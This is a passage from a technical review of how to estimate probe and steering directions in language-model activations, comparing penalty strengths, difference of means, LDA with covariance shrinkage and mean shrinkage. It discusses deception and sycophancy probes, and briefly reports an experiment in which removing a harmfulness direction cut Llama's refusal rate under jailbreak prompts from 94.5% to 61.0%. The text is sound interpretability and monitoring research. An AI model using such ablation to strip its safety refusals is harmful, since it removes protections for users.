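A very weak penalty on separable data leads to the maximum-margin direction. Suppose the nearest examples lie at distance m from the best boundary for one direction and at a larger distance m′ for another. For weights of length R, the mean loss along the first direction is at least about e^(−Rm)/n, because a single example contributes that much. Along the second, it is at most e^(−Rm′). The second direction therefore has the lower loss once R exceeds log(n)/(m′ − m). As λ goes to zero, R grows without limit and the weights converge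 to the direction with the largest margin. R grows roughly as log(1/λ), so λ may have to fall by many orders of magnitude before the direction nearly stops changing. Gradient descent without a penalty approaches the same direction just as slowly.

This end of the path matters in practice because real activations are usually separable. Gao and colleagues found a hyperplane with no training errors in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset. The solver did not always converge, so the true number may be higher.

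Adjusting the penalty can't correct for an unlucky sample. In the four-example case from the beginning, the estimated direction moves from (1, 2) under a weak penalty to (2, 5) under a strong one. It is never close to the concept direction (1, 0), because noise makes up at least four fifths of its squared length at every penalty strength.

### The penalty with unlimited data

L2 penalties are usually presented as a remedy for small samples, but they change the direction even when there is no sampling noise. For two Gaussian classes of equal size with a common covariance Σ, the first condition simplifies to

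w ∝ (Σ + (λ/ω)I)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where I is the identity matrix and ω is the average of s(1 − s), which is at most 1/4. The penalty acts like extra variance of at least 4λ in every direction. Where the real variance is much smaller than this, the probe follows the difference of means. Where it is much larger, the probe reduces the weight.

The results below show the effect in the earlier example, where a second feature lies at 60 degrees to the truth direction. They come from solving the condition numerically.

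| λ | Cosine with the truth direction | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.92 | 96.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 95.7% |
| 1 | 0.997 | 93.5% |
| Very large | 1.00 | 92.1% |

A researcher who chose λ by accuracy would choose the weakest penalty, which gives the worst direction in the table. This example favours strong penalties because the difference of means is exactly the truth direction. If the second feature were more common among true statements, a strong penalty would give a direction that includes the whole confound.

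The formula also shows that the strength of a given λ depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying all activations by 10 multiplies their variances by 100, so λ must also be 100 times as large to give the same direction. Activations usually grow from layer to layer, so if they aren't rescaled, the same λ is a weaker penalty in late layers than in early ones.

### What rescaling does to the strong end

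Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation makes λ easier to compare across layers. It also changes where the path ends. In the rescaled coordinates, a strong penalty gives weights proportional to dⱼ/SDⱼ, where dⱼ is the difference of means in coordinate j and SDⱼ is that coordinate's standard deviation. To apply the probe to the original activations, the researcher divides each weight by SDⱼ again. The limit is then

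wⱼ ∝ dⱼ/SDⱼ²

which is not the raw difference of means. Suppose that the means differ by 1 in each of two coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The raw difference is (1, 1), but the strongly penalized probe points along (0.01, 1), and the cosine between them is 0.71.

The second division is correct for detection because it leaves every score unchanged. Steering, however, adds a displacement to the activation, and a displacement in rescaled coordinates is converted to the original ones by multiplying by SDⱼ. Multiplying dⱼ/SDⱼ by SDⱼ gives dⱼ, the difference of means. The same fitted probe therefore gives one direction for detection and another for steering. Gao and colleagues use the divided weights for both, so even their most strongly penalized probes would not steer along the difference of means.

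Rescaling also doesn't remove the correlations between coordinates. The total variance of 4,096 rescaled coordinates is 4,096, and if most of it lies in 50 directions, each of those has a variance of about 80. The penalty would then have to be well above 20 to reach the strong end. With 1,000 training examples, Gao and colleagues search penalties only up to 10.

### When is a very strong penalty best?

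*The Role of Regularization in Classification of High-dimensional Noisy Gaussian Mixture* (Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) analyzes penalized classifiers in an idealized case: two overlapping Gaussian clusters, with n and p both large and in a fixed ratio. In some cases, regularization lets the classifier reach Bayes-optimal performance, meaning no other method could do better on average with the same data.

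When two equal clusters have the same variance in every direction, and nothing is known in advance about the direction between them, the difference of means contains all the information the labelled data hold about that direction. A very strong L2 penalty returns this vector. A weaker penalty weights the examples unevenly, which adds noise without any benefit, because there is no uneven variance to correct for.

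A weak penalty can do only slightly worse than a strong one. In the earlier illustration with 250 examples per class and 4,096 equally noisy coordinates, the strong-penalty limit has a cosine of 0.66 with the true direction and an accuracy of 95.0%. If we treat every example as a support vector, which is nearly right here, the weak-penalty limit (the maximum-margin direction) has a cosine of about 0.62 and an accuracy of 93.8%.

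Real activations break the assumption of equal variance in every direction, so the difference of means is no longer the most accurate direction. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) extends the theory to clusters with any means and covariances, and finds that its exact formulas describe learning curves on real binary classification tasks well. But computing the best λ from these formulas requires the true means and covariances, and a researcher who knew those could calculate the direction directly, without training a probe.

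Unequal class sizes cause a different problem, which affects the threshold more than the direction. If 10% of the examples are positive, a very strong penalty leaves the weights near zero and the intercept at log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, so the probe labels every example negative. Its accuracy is 90%, the same as for a probe with no information, even though its direction is the difference of means and may rank the examples well. Choosing λ by accuracy would reject this direction because of its threshold. AUROC avoids the problem because it depends only on the ranking.

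Mignacco and colleagues also describe a peak in test error when the penalty is weak. The peak occurs near the sample size at which the classifier can only just fit the training data, because a perfect fit there requires large, erratic weights. Near that size, adding examples can make a weakly penalized probe worse. A probe trained on a few hundred examples in 4,096 dimensions is far below that size, but one trained on thousands might not be.

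### Does accuracy identify the best direction?

Gao and colleagues studied a different model, in which the activations form a single Gaussian cloud with equal variance in all directions. The probability of a positive label follows a logistic curve along one true direction. They split the fitted weights into a component of length α along the true direction and a noise component of length σ orthogonal to it. (This α is unrelated to the steering strength.) When n and p are large, both lengths approach values that depend only on n/p, λ and the strength of the signal.

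The cosine with the true direction is then α/√(α² + σ²), and the predicted cosine between probes from two independent samples is

α²/(α² + σ²)

This is the probe's version of the earlier formula 1/(1 + r/n), with σ²/α² in place of r/n. Unlike r/n, σ/α depends on λ and can both rise and fall as λ increases, so an intermediate penalty can be best.

For a given signal strength, test accuracy in this model also depends only on α/σ. The penalty that gives the best accuracy therefore also gives the best cosine with the true direction and the greatest stability. Real activations have uneven variance, so tuning λ for accuracy alone is not enough. In the two-dimensional table above, accuracy fell as the cosine rose. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the difference of means was less accurate than the tuned probe but more stable.

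Gao and colleagues tested the theory on real activations by varying the number of training examples in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. A predictor based on their accuracy formula had a median rank correlation of 0.86 with measured accuracy across six sample sizes. This is weaker support than it appears, because accuracy nearly always rises with more data, so any predictor that also rises would correlate with it. They also report the best correlation over a range of penalties for each combination, which favours the theory. Since p was fixed within each combination, the test can't show that accuracy depends on n/p rather than on n alone.

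### Tuned and fixed penalties compared

The main experiment covers six datasets of human-written text and six chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In each of five random splits, Gao and colleagues used 64% of the examples for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing. At every layer, they tried 100 penalties and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy. They then refitted the probe on the training and validation examples together. The comparison probe had a fixed penalty of λ = 1/n, the default in the scikit-learn library.

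At the layer with the best validation accuracy, the tuned probe averaged 86.64% on test data, 3.08 percentage points above the probe with a fixed penalty and 3.96 above the difference of means. Each model's average over the datasets had a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points across splits, so this variation is too small to explain the gains. The published results, averaged over the six models, show where the gains come from.

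| Dataset | Tuned penalty | Fixed penalty | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.0% |
| Sarcastic headlines | 92.6% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| CounterFact (factual statements) | 84.3% | 80.0% | 79.8% |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 76.1% | 70.2% | 69.9% |
| CommonClaim (general claims) | 73.4% | 67.1% | 69.9% |

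Tuning the penalty made no difference on the cities dataset and added about 6 points on the two hardest datasets. On CommonClaim, the probe with the default penalty did worse than the difference of means. A probe can fit noise more easily when the signal is weak, so in theory we would expect the default penalty to be too weak on hard datasets.

The 3.96-point gap between the tuned probe and the difference of means may overstate how much their directions differ. The probe fitted its intercept, while the difference of means used a threshold halfway between the two class means, so some of the gap could come from the threshold. Comparing AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, would show how much.

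A simple tuned probe also did about as well as xRFM, a more elaborate nonlinear classifier. The probe scored 0.28 points higher, but this lead depends partly on how the examples were split. In the main experiment, statements about the same subject could fall on both sides of a split. When Gao and colleagues kept each CounterFact subject on one side, the tuned probe's lead on that dataset shrank from 1.94 points to 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.59 to 0.61. They did not repeat the comparison with the fixed penalty or the difference of means, so we don't know whether grouping statements by subject would change the gain from tuning.

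Grouping by subject raised the tuned probe's accuracy on CounterFact slightly, from 84.3% to 85.8%, although removing shared subjects usually makes a test harder. This is possibly because a subject can appear in both a true and a false statement, so a probe that has memorized the label of one would tend to get the other wrong. Splits that share subjects between training and test data can therefore bias accuracy in either direction.

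### Stability under different penalties

Gao and colleagues measured stability on three of the models and all six datasets, for a total of 18 combinations and 768 layers. In each of 20 runs, they dropped a random 20% of the examples and chose λ again. They then computed the mean absolute cosine between the resulting directions. After averaging over layers, the median across the combinations was 0.90 for the tuned probe, 0.81 for the fixed penalty and 0.99 for the difference of means. The tuned probe was more stable than the fixed one in 15 of the 18 combinations.

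These runs share most of their examples, which inflates the cosines, so the cosines can't be compared with the formula α²/(α² + σ²) for independent samples. For the difference of means, the earlier conversion turns 0.99 into about 0.96 between disjoint samples of the same size. The conversion does not hold for the probes, because it implies an expected cosine of at least 0.80 for runs that overlap this much, and the fixed penalty scored as low as 0.68 in the Gemma model. If it did hold, it would turn 0.90 into 0.56 and 0.81 into 0.06. The ranking is probably right, but these numbers don't show how well two tuned probes from separate samples would agree.

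The scores for the most stable layer are even less informative, since the median was 1.00 for the tuned probe, the fixed penalty and the difference of means. Almost any estimator will be stable at a layer where activations vary in only a few directions, whether or not the layer represents the concept.

A stronger penalty doesn't guarantee a more stable direction. It moves the direction toward the difference of means, which keeps all the noise in the directions where activations vary most. A moderate penalty reduces the weight on those directions, and if the concept lies elsewhere, this can remove more noise than the uneven weighting adds. Only a measurement on the data at hand can show which effect is larger.

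### Why the two estimators often agree

The path also helps to interpret the cosines that *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports between the logistic regression and difference-of-means directions. The four averages range from 0.80 for honesty in Qwen to 0.99 for compassion in Llama, all with the penalty set at C = 1. The honesty data had 50 scenarios, each with one honest and one dishonest response, so n is 100. If C has its usual meaning in scikit-learn, λ is 0.01.

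A cosine of 0.99 does not show that either direction is accurate, because both estimators used the same examples and so share the same noise. With 100 examples and thousands of dimensions, most examples can be support vectors, and the probe is then close to a plain average even if the labels are random.

The paper suggests that logistic regression may be preferable when the classes overlap, as they do for honesty in Qwen, because it optimizes the separation between them. This is a good reason to use it for detection, but for steering, the evidence from Marks and Tegmark and from Sadeghi and Becker mostly favours directions closer to the difference of means.

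Repeating the fit with stronger penalties would show why the cosine between the probe and the difference of means is 0.80. Without coordinate-by-coordinate rescaling, this cosine must approach 1 as λ grows. If held-out AUROC stays level as the cosine rises, the probe's departure from the difference of means did not help and was probably noise, but if AUROC falls, the probe had rotated to exploit real structure in the variance.

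### Label smoothing

Label smoothing is another common way to stop a classifier's weights from growing without limit. It replaces the labels 1 and 0 with softer targets such as 0.95 and 0.05. The loss for each example is then lowest at a finite score, here log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for a positive and −2.94 for a negative. Moving the score farther from zero than this increases the loss, even though the example is on the correct side.

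With logit regularization, training moves the scores in each class as close as possible to a target instead of maximizing the margin (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026, *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*). It therefore finds the direction with the smallest spread of scores relative to their mean. For Gaussian data, Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi prove that this direction is Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), the same one that logistic regression reaches with unlimited data.

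The strength of the smoothing has little effect on the direction. In simulations with a similar penalty on the scores, Beck and colleagues found that the direction changed abruptly as soon as the penalty was above zero and then stayed nearly constant, while the length of the weights kept changing. Smoothing therefore leads to the direction suited to detection and can't replace λ as a way to move toward the difference of means.

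With more dimensions than examples, label smoothing doesn't prevent a probe from fitting noise perfectly. The probe can match every training example's target score exactly, whether the labels are real or random. Gradient descent from zero finds the shortest weight vector that does this, which points in the same direction as the maximum-margin solution when every example is a support vector.

Smoothing can help once there are more examples. Beck and colleagues analyzed a case in which the concept coordinate has no noise within a class, so a perfect classifier exists. Ordinary logistic regression needs about two examples per dimension to find it, and with smoothing one is enough. For p = 4,096, smoothing would reduce the number of examples needed from about 8,192 to 4,096, which is still far more than most concept directions are based on.

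### What "λ = 10" means

Papers and software use the same symbols for different penalties. The table converts the common forms to the λ used here.

| What the software minimizes | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|
| Mean loss + (λ/2)‖w‖² | λ |
| C × summed loss + ½‖w‖² (scikit-learn) | 1/(Cn) |
| Summed loss + (a/2)‖w‖² | a/n |
| Mean loss + a‖w‖² | 2a |

In scikit-learn, C is therefore 1/(λn), and a larger C means a weaker penalty. Keeping C fixed while adding data lowers λ. When Gao and colleagues refit a probe on the larger combined set, they multiply λ by the ratio of the old sample size to the new one, which keeps C the same.

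The value of λ alone can be ambiguous by a factor of several hundred. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes on rescaled activations with λ = 10, which they say exactly reproduces the setting of the deception probes built by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). Their deception data contain two versions of each of 306 facts, and 80% of the facts were for training, which gives about 490 training examples.

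If 10 stands for 1/C, then C is 0.1 and λ is 10/490, or about 0.02, which is equivalent to adding at least 0.08 to the variance in each direction. If 10 multiplies the penalty added to the mean loss, then λ is 10 and C is about 0.0002, which is equivalent to adding at least 40. The average variance after rescaling is 1, so the second probe would be much closer to the strong end. The number fits both readings, and the first is common enough that Gao and colleagues also define λ as 1/C in one of their analyses. If the probe trains on individual tokens, n is the number of tokens and the two values of λ differ even more.

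Anyone with the fitted weights and the training data can settle the question. Rearranging the condition at the start of this section gives

λ = ‖(1/n) Σᵢ sᵢyᵢxᵢ‖ / ‖w‖

where xᵢ are the activations after any rescaling. The result is reliable only if the solver converged.

Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression was better for detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while the difference of means was better for steering them. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. However, they tested logistic regression with only one penalty strength, and a different λ might have given a probe that did well at both detection and steering.

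### A procedure for choosing λ

1. Split the data by group, such as subject or template, into training, validation and test sets.
2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate from the training set only, and apply them unchanged to the other sets.
3. Fit the probe for a wide range of penalties, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Extend the range upward until the direction stops changing.
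4. For each penalty, record the validation AUROC, the cosine between probes from two disjoint halves of the training groups, and the cosine with the difference of means. Plot all three against λ.
5. Among the penalties whose AUROC is indistinguishable from the best, choose the strongest.
6. Refit on the training and validation data with the same C, and use the test set once.

The strongest penalty is preferable in step 5 because it weights the examples as evenly as the data will support. Gao and colleagues apply a narrow version of this rule. They try the strongest penalties first and switch to a weaker one only if it has strictly higher validation accuracy. One more correct answer is therefore enough to change the choice, and among 100 penalties, some will gain an answer or two by chance.

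Allowing for sampling error makes the choice of penalty less arbitrary. Suppose two penalties give different answers on 10 of 200 validation examples. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1.6 percentage points, so a 1-point lead is not enough reason to prefer the weaker penalty. If the validation examples come in groups, the standard error should be computed over groups, which usually makes it larger.

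Stability alone is not a safe criterion, because a direction that ignored the data would be perfectly stable, and so would one that followed a strong confound such as sentence length. The plot is most useful when the curves point to different penalties. If AUROC peaks at a weak penalty while the split-half cosine keeps rising as the penalty gets stronger, a detector should use the weaker penalty. For steering, it makes sense to try both the stronger penalty and the plain difference of means and compare their effects on the model's output.

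A single λ also penalizes every direction equally, so tuning it has limited benefit when the noise varies widely across directions. Shrinking an estimate of the covariance addresses this more directly. Others can reproduce the direction only if the paper states λ or C, the objective it appears in, the number of training examples and how the activations were rescaled.

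## Shrinking the covariance and the mean

A researcher can compute the direction suited to detection without training a probe. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses the formula

w = S⁻¹d

where d is the difference of means and S is the sample covariance of the activations around their class means. For Gaussian classes with a common covariance, this gives the same direction as logistic regression when data are unlimited. With limited data the inverse causes trouble, because it divides by estimated variances and the smallest estimates are far too small.

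### What goes wrong in the inverse

With n examples in two classes, the deviations from the class means span at most n − 2 directions. For 500 examples in 4,096 dimensions, S has zero variance in at least 3,598 directions and cannot be inverted. A common workaround, the pseudo-inverse, inverts S in the other 498 directions and ignores the rest. If all coordinates are equally noisy, those 498 directions are random with respect to the concept, so the cosine between w and the true direction is at most about √(498/4,096) = 0.35. The plain difference of means reached 0.66 in the earlier illustration with the same number of examples. *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* (Bickel and Levina, 2004) proved that the worst-case error of the pseudo-inverse rule approaches 50%, the error rate of random guessing, as p/n grows without limit.

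Once n exceeds p by enough, S has an inverse, but a poor one. The eigenvalues of S are the sample variances along its principal axes. Ledoit and Wolf (2004) explain in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices* that these are more spread out than the true variances, with the largest too large and the smallest too small, because the axes come from the same sample. The last axis is the direction in which these examples happened to vary least, so new examples will vary more along it.

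The table shows the size of the effect when the true variance is 1 in every direction. The values come from standard results in random matrix theory. The last column assumes that the difference of means is known exactly, so all the error comes from S.

| Examples per dimension | Examples if p = 4,096 | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Cosine of w with the correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
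| 1.2 | 4,915 | 0.008 | 3.7 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 8,192 | 0.09 | 2.9 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 40,960 | 0.47 | 1.7 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 409,600 | 0.81 | 1.2 | 0.995 |

The cosine is √(1 − p/n). The textbook rule of ten examples per dimension is about right for plain inversion, but it has no basis for the difference of means.

### A small example

Suppose the means differ by (2, 0.2) in two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 4 and 0.01. Multiplying by the inverse covariance divides each difference by its variance and gives weights of (0.5, 20). If the sample variance of the second coordinate is 0.002 instead of 0.01, the second weight becomes 100. Adding 1 to each variance before dividing gives weights of (0.4, 0.198), and the same error changes the second weight only to 0.1996.

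With only two coordinates, the error mostly changes the length of w, because the second coordinate dominates either way. The direction becomes less accurate when several coordinates have small variances and the errors differ between them. If a third coordinate is just like the second but has a correct variance estimate, w changes from (0.5, 20, 20) to (0.5, 100, 20), and the cosine between the two vectors is 0.83.

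Noise in the means distorts the weights even if the variances are exact. With 100 examples per class, the class means of a coordinate with variance 0.01 and no relation to the concept will differ by about ±0.014 by chance. Dividing by the variance gives this coordinate a weight of about ±1.4, nearly three times the size of the real weight of 0.5 on the first coordinate.

Adding 1 is too much here, however. The ideal direction (0.5, 20) would classify new examples with 87% accuracy, while (0.4, 0.198) reaches only 70%, about the same as the difference of means. Adding 0.01 instead gives (0.499, 10) and 86% accuracy. The error in the second variance then raises the second component from 10 to 17, compared with 20 to 100 when nothing is added. The right amount to add depends on the size of the true variances and on how far the sample estimates are from them.

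### Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage

Ledoit and Wolf calculate the amount from the data. Their estimate is a weighted average of S and a matrix with the same variance in every direction:

Σ̂ = (1 − α)S + αmI

where I is the identity matrix and m is the average of the p variances. The weight α that minimizes the expected squared error of the estimate is

α = E‖S − Σ‖² / E‖S − mI‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix, and Σ is the true covariance. The denominator measures how far S departs from equal variances, and α is the share of that departure due to sampling error. If the true variances are equal, the departure is all sampling error, so α is 1 and LDA reduces to the difference of means.

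The true Σ is unknown, but S is an average of one matrix per example. The spread of those matrices around their average shows how much error S contains, just as the spread of a set of numbers gives the standard error of their mean. For roughly Gaussian activations with effective dimension k, the formula becomes

α ≈ (k + 1) / (k + 1 + n(1 − k/p))

With p = 4,096 and 500 examples, α is about 0.09 when k is 50 and 0.73 when k is 1,000. With 100 examples and k = 50, α is 0.34.

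A fixed ridge replaces S with S + λI. Since the length of w doesn't matter, this gives the same direction as Ledoit–Wolf when λ = αm/(1 − α). For k = 50, this λ is about 0.10 times the average variance with 500 examples and 0.52 times with 100. A fixed ridge can match Ledoit–Wolf on any one dataset, but the same λ will be too strong or too weak at another layer or sample size.

Ledoit–Wolf has two weaknesses for this purpose. First, it chooses α to minimize the error in the covariance matrix, which depends mostly on the large variances, but w is most sensitive to the small ones. *A Direct Approach to Sparse Discriminant Analysis in Ultra-high Dimensions* makes the related point that a better estimate of the inverse covariance need not give a better classifier. Second, it assumes the examples are independent, so it underestimates the error in S and shrinks too little if many examples share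 a template. Choosing λ on held-out groups avoids both problems if there are enough groups.

### Using only the variances

Another option is to ignore the correlations and divide each coordinate of d by that coordinate's variance. Statisticians call this the independence rule or naive Bayes. A strongly penalized probe on rescaled activations gives roughly the same direction. This method requires estimating only p variances, and a few hundred examples are enough to estimate each one reasonably well.

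Bickel and Levina worked out how much accuracy the independence rule can lose by ignoring correlations. Let K be the largest possible ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the true correlation matrix. If n is large compared with log p, the rule's worst-case separation between the classes is 2√K/(1 + K) times that of the ideal direction. If the ideal direction has 95% accuracy, the rule's worst-case accuracy is 83% for K = 10, 72% for K = 30 and 63% for K = 100. They estimate K at about 30 for gene measurements from leukaemia patients, where the independence rule did much better than full LDA.

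The guarantee is weak for data with a few dominant directions. In an example from Bickel and Levina, every pair of coordinates has the same correlation. With a correlation of 0.1 and p = 4,096, K is about 456, and worst-case accuracy is close to chance. Language-model activations may have a similarly large K. But the worst case occurs only when the difference of means lies in a particularly unfavorable direction, so actual results can be much better.

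The independence rule also depends on the choice of coordinate axes, because rotating the activations changes which correlations it ignores and therefore the direction it finds. With Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage or a fixed ridge, the direction rotates with the activations but is otherwise unchanged.

### An ablation on harmful prompts

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) compares these options on language models. Its detector, HERALD, computes an LDA direction at every layer to separate harmful prompts from safe ones. It measures how far a prompt's last-token activation points along each layer's direction, summarizes the sequence of measurements in seven numbers, and passes them to a small neural network. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

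| Direction | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo2 7B | "F1@100" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA, plain inverse | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.7 | 52.1 |
| LDA, variances only | 85.2 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 78.3 |
| LDA, fixed ridge (λ = 0.01) | 86.0 | 85.9 | 89.0 | 81.7 |
| LDA, Ledoit–Wolf | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 | 79.6 |
| Difference of means | 85.8 | 85.5 | 88.5 | not reported |
| Random direction | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 | not reported |

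LDA needed shrinkage to be usable. On Llama 8B, LDA with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage beats LDA with the plain inverse by 25 points, but it beats the difference of means, which needs no covariance, by only 0.5.

The plain inverse also scored well below a random direction, which is odd if the estimate is merely noisy. One likely reason is that HERALD trains its neural network on the same prompts that supplied the directions. A direction fitted to noise separates those prompts much better than new ones, so the network learns a pattern that doesn't hold for new prompts. Sampling error may not be the only cause. Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute the problem to having far fewer examples than dimensions, but their experiment on training size includes runs with 10,000 samples and with the full set. With 10,000 examples and 4,096 dimensions, S should have an inverse, and the theory above predicts that LDA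 would keep about 77% of the ideal separation. Numerical errors in directions with almost no variance may have made the result worse.

The last column, "F1@100", seems to contradict Mohammad and Bayazıt's claim that Ledoit–Wolf has a particular advantage when data are scarce. They don't define the label in that table, but it almost certainly means F1 after training on 100 samples, because the Ledoit–Wolf score of 79.6 equals HERALD's score on Llama 8B at that sample size in another experiment. It is unclear whether that means 100 per class or in total. On this measure, Ledoit–Wolf beats the variances-only rule, but the fixed ridge beats Ledoit–Wolf by 2.1 points. The column has no error bars, and with so few training samples another draw could change the order, so it is not good evidence that the ridge is better.

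These scores are also weak evidence that the directions are accurate, because even random directions score 77 to 80. Mohammad and Bayazıt report cosines of 0.972 to 0.994 between Ledoit–Wolf directions from five random splits, each using 80% of the data for training. The training sets share most of their examples, although they call the splits independent. For a difference of means, a cosine of 0.972 with this much overlap would correspond to about 0.86 between disjoint training sets of the same size. This conversion is only a rough guide for LDA.

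In a separate experiment, they removed the direction from Llama's activations at one layer while the model responded to 200 jailbreak prompts, meant to get around its safety training. The refusal rate fell from 94.5% to 61.0%. The direction evidently affects behaviour, but without the same test on a difference of means, we can't tell whether adjusting for the covariance helped. For adding a direction, Sadeghi and Becker's results favour the plain difference of means, which doesn't require inverting the covariance.

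### Shrinking the mean toward zero

The difference of means also contains noise, and the best-known remedy is James–Stein shrinkage. In its simplest form, it multiplies the whole vector by one number:

(1 − (T/n)/‖d‖²) · d

where T/n is the expected squared length of the noise. When all coordinates are equally noisy, the exact version lowers the expected squared error in three or more dimensions, whatever the true mean is.

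With r = 100 and 100 pairs, the factor is about 0.5 and the expected squared error falls by half. But the direction doesn't change, so its cosine with the true mean remains 0.71. For steering, this kind of shrinkage is equivalent to using a lower coefficient. It has no effect if the researcher then divides the vector by its length.

The direction changes only if the coordinates shrink by different amounts. The best shrinkage factor for coordinate j is δⱼ²/(δⱼ² + Tⱼ/n), where δⱼ is the true difference and Tⱼ is the variance in that coordinate. Coordinates with a clear signal stay almost unchanged, while noisy ones shrink toward zero. The δⱼ are unknown, so any practical method needs an assumption about where the signal is.

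A crude version sets all small differences to zero. In the earlier illustration with 250 examples per class, the noise in each coordinate of d has a standard deviation of 0.09. Suppose the whole signal lies in 100 coordinates, each with a true difference of 0.5. Setting every difference smaller than 0.25 to zero then raises the cosine with the true direction from 0.66 to about 0.95. If the same total signal is spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, each true difference is only 0.08, and the same rule lowers the cosine to about 0.16.

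The same assumption matters for the variances-only rule. Fan and Fan show that the rule can be as poor as guessing when it uses all the features, because noise accumulates in the estimated class means. This is consistent with Bickel and Levina's guarantee because they assume that the true means become small in later coordinates, and they shrink those coordinates more. A researcher has no comparable way to know in advance which coordinates of a residual stream carry honesty or refusal.

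### Shrinking toward another direction

A researcher may instead have a direction from related data, such as several other honesty datasets. The estimate can then move toward this target t instead of toward zero:

d′ = (1 − w)d + wt, with w = (T/n)/‖d − t‖²

where w is now a single weight, capped at 1. The formula gives the target more weight when d is noisy and less when d and t differ by more than noise can explain. Chen, Owen and Shi (2013), in *Data enriched linear regression*, use a version of it to combine a small, reliable dataset with a larger one that may be biased. With at least three coefficients, it has a lower expected squared error than the small dataset alone, however large the bias.

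That guarantee doesn't extend to the direction. The table uses r = 100, and the true mean and both targets have length 1. One target has a cosine of 0.8 with the true mean, and the other is at a right angle to it. The values use the weight that minimizes the expected squared error.

| Pairs | Target | Cosine with the true mean | Cosine between two samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | None | 0.45 | 0.20 |
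| 25 | Related (0.8) | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| 25 | Unrelated (0) | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 100 | None | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 100 | Related (0.8) | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 100 | Unrelated (0) | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Shrinking toward the related target helps greatly with 25 pairs, although the result is barely better than the target alone. With 500 pairs the gain is small, from 0.91 to 0.93. A target is therefore most useful when there are too few pairs for a good estimate and the target is closer to the true mean than that estimate is.

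Shrinking toward an unrelated target makes the estimated direction less accurate but more stable across samples. With 25 pairs, the expected squared error falls from 4 to 1.33, as the theory predicts, but the cosine with the true mean also falls, from 0.45 to 0.33. The agreement between samples nearly triples because both estimates contain the same wrong vector. With a fixed weight of 0.9 on this target, estimates from two samples would have a cosine of 0.95 with each other but only 0.11 with the true mean. Resampling the pairs can't reveal this error because the target stays the same.

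Calculating the shrinkage weight from the data reduces the risk that shrinkage will make an estimate worse. In *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator*, Hausser and Strimmer (2008) estimated the frequencies of 1,000 categories in simulated data. Fixed priors sometimes did worse than no shrinkage, while a weight calculated from the data did well in all four of their scenarios.

A different formula can largely avoid the loss from an unrelated target. Seong, Hong and Jung (2026), in *Augmented James-Stein estimation for leading eigenvectors and eigenspaces in high dimensions*, study principal components, the directions of greatest variance. They don't add the target to the estimate. They keep the part of the estimate that already lies along the target and shrink everything else by a factor of 1 − τ, where

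τ = (1 − ρ²)/(1 − s)

Here s is the squared cosine between the estimate and the target, and ρ², which is estimated from the data, is the squared cosine between the estimate and the true direction. If the target is irrelevant, the estimate has almost no component along it, so nearly the whole vector shrinks by the same factor and its direction stays the same.

The same geometry applies to a difference of means if its noise spreads over many directions. A researcher could estimate ρ² as 2c/(1 + c), where c is the split-half cosine. For 25 pairs in the example above, this gives a cosine of 0.82 with the related target and leaves the cosine with the unrelated target at 0.45. When the effective dimension is low, noise can by chance have a sizeable component along an unrelated target, which the method would then amplify.

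The sentiment directions of Said and colleagues would be a good case for trying this, because they were fairly stable for English but not for Yoruba. Shrinking the Yoruba direction toward the English one would help if sentiment has a similar direction in both languages. If the English examples had a confound such as length, shrinking would introduce it into the Yoruba direction. The shrunken direction also couldn't be used as evidence that the languages share a direction, because shrinking itself makes the two directions more similar.

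This literature has no tests of mean shrinkage on language-model activations. Chen and colleagues study shrinkage for regression, Hausser and Strimmer for category frequencies, and Seong and colleagues for principal components. The steering and probing studies described earlier don't compare a shrunken difference of means with a plain one. Such a test would need little new data. A researcher could take 500 pairs, estimate a direction from 25 of them with and without shrinkage toward a target from other datasets, and compare each estimate with the difference of means from the remaining 475.

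## Checking that a stable direction is the right one

Shrinking toward a wrong target gives a direction that barely changes between samples but points away from the concept. A dataset can cause the same problem without shrinkage if something other than the concept differs consistently between its positive and negative examples. Every new pair repeats the error, so averaging over more pairs doesn't remove it.

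### A cue that every positive example shares

Suppose a researcher collects pairs of honest and dishonest answers, and every honest answer is a bulleted list. Honesty shifts the mean activation by a vector of length 1, and the list format shifts it by a vector of length 0.75 at a right angle to the first. The true mean of the pair differences then has length 1.25, and its cosine with the honesty vector is 0.80. The table uses a total variance of 30.

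| Pairs | Cosine between two samples | Cosine with honesty | Cosine with honesty if there were no cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

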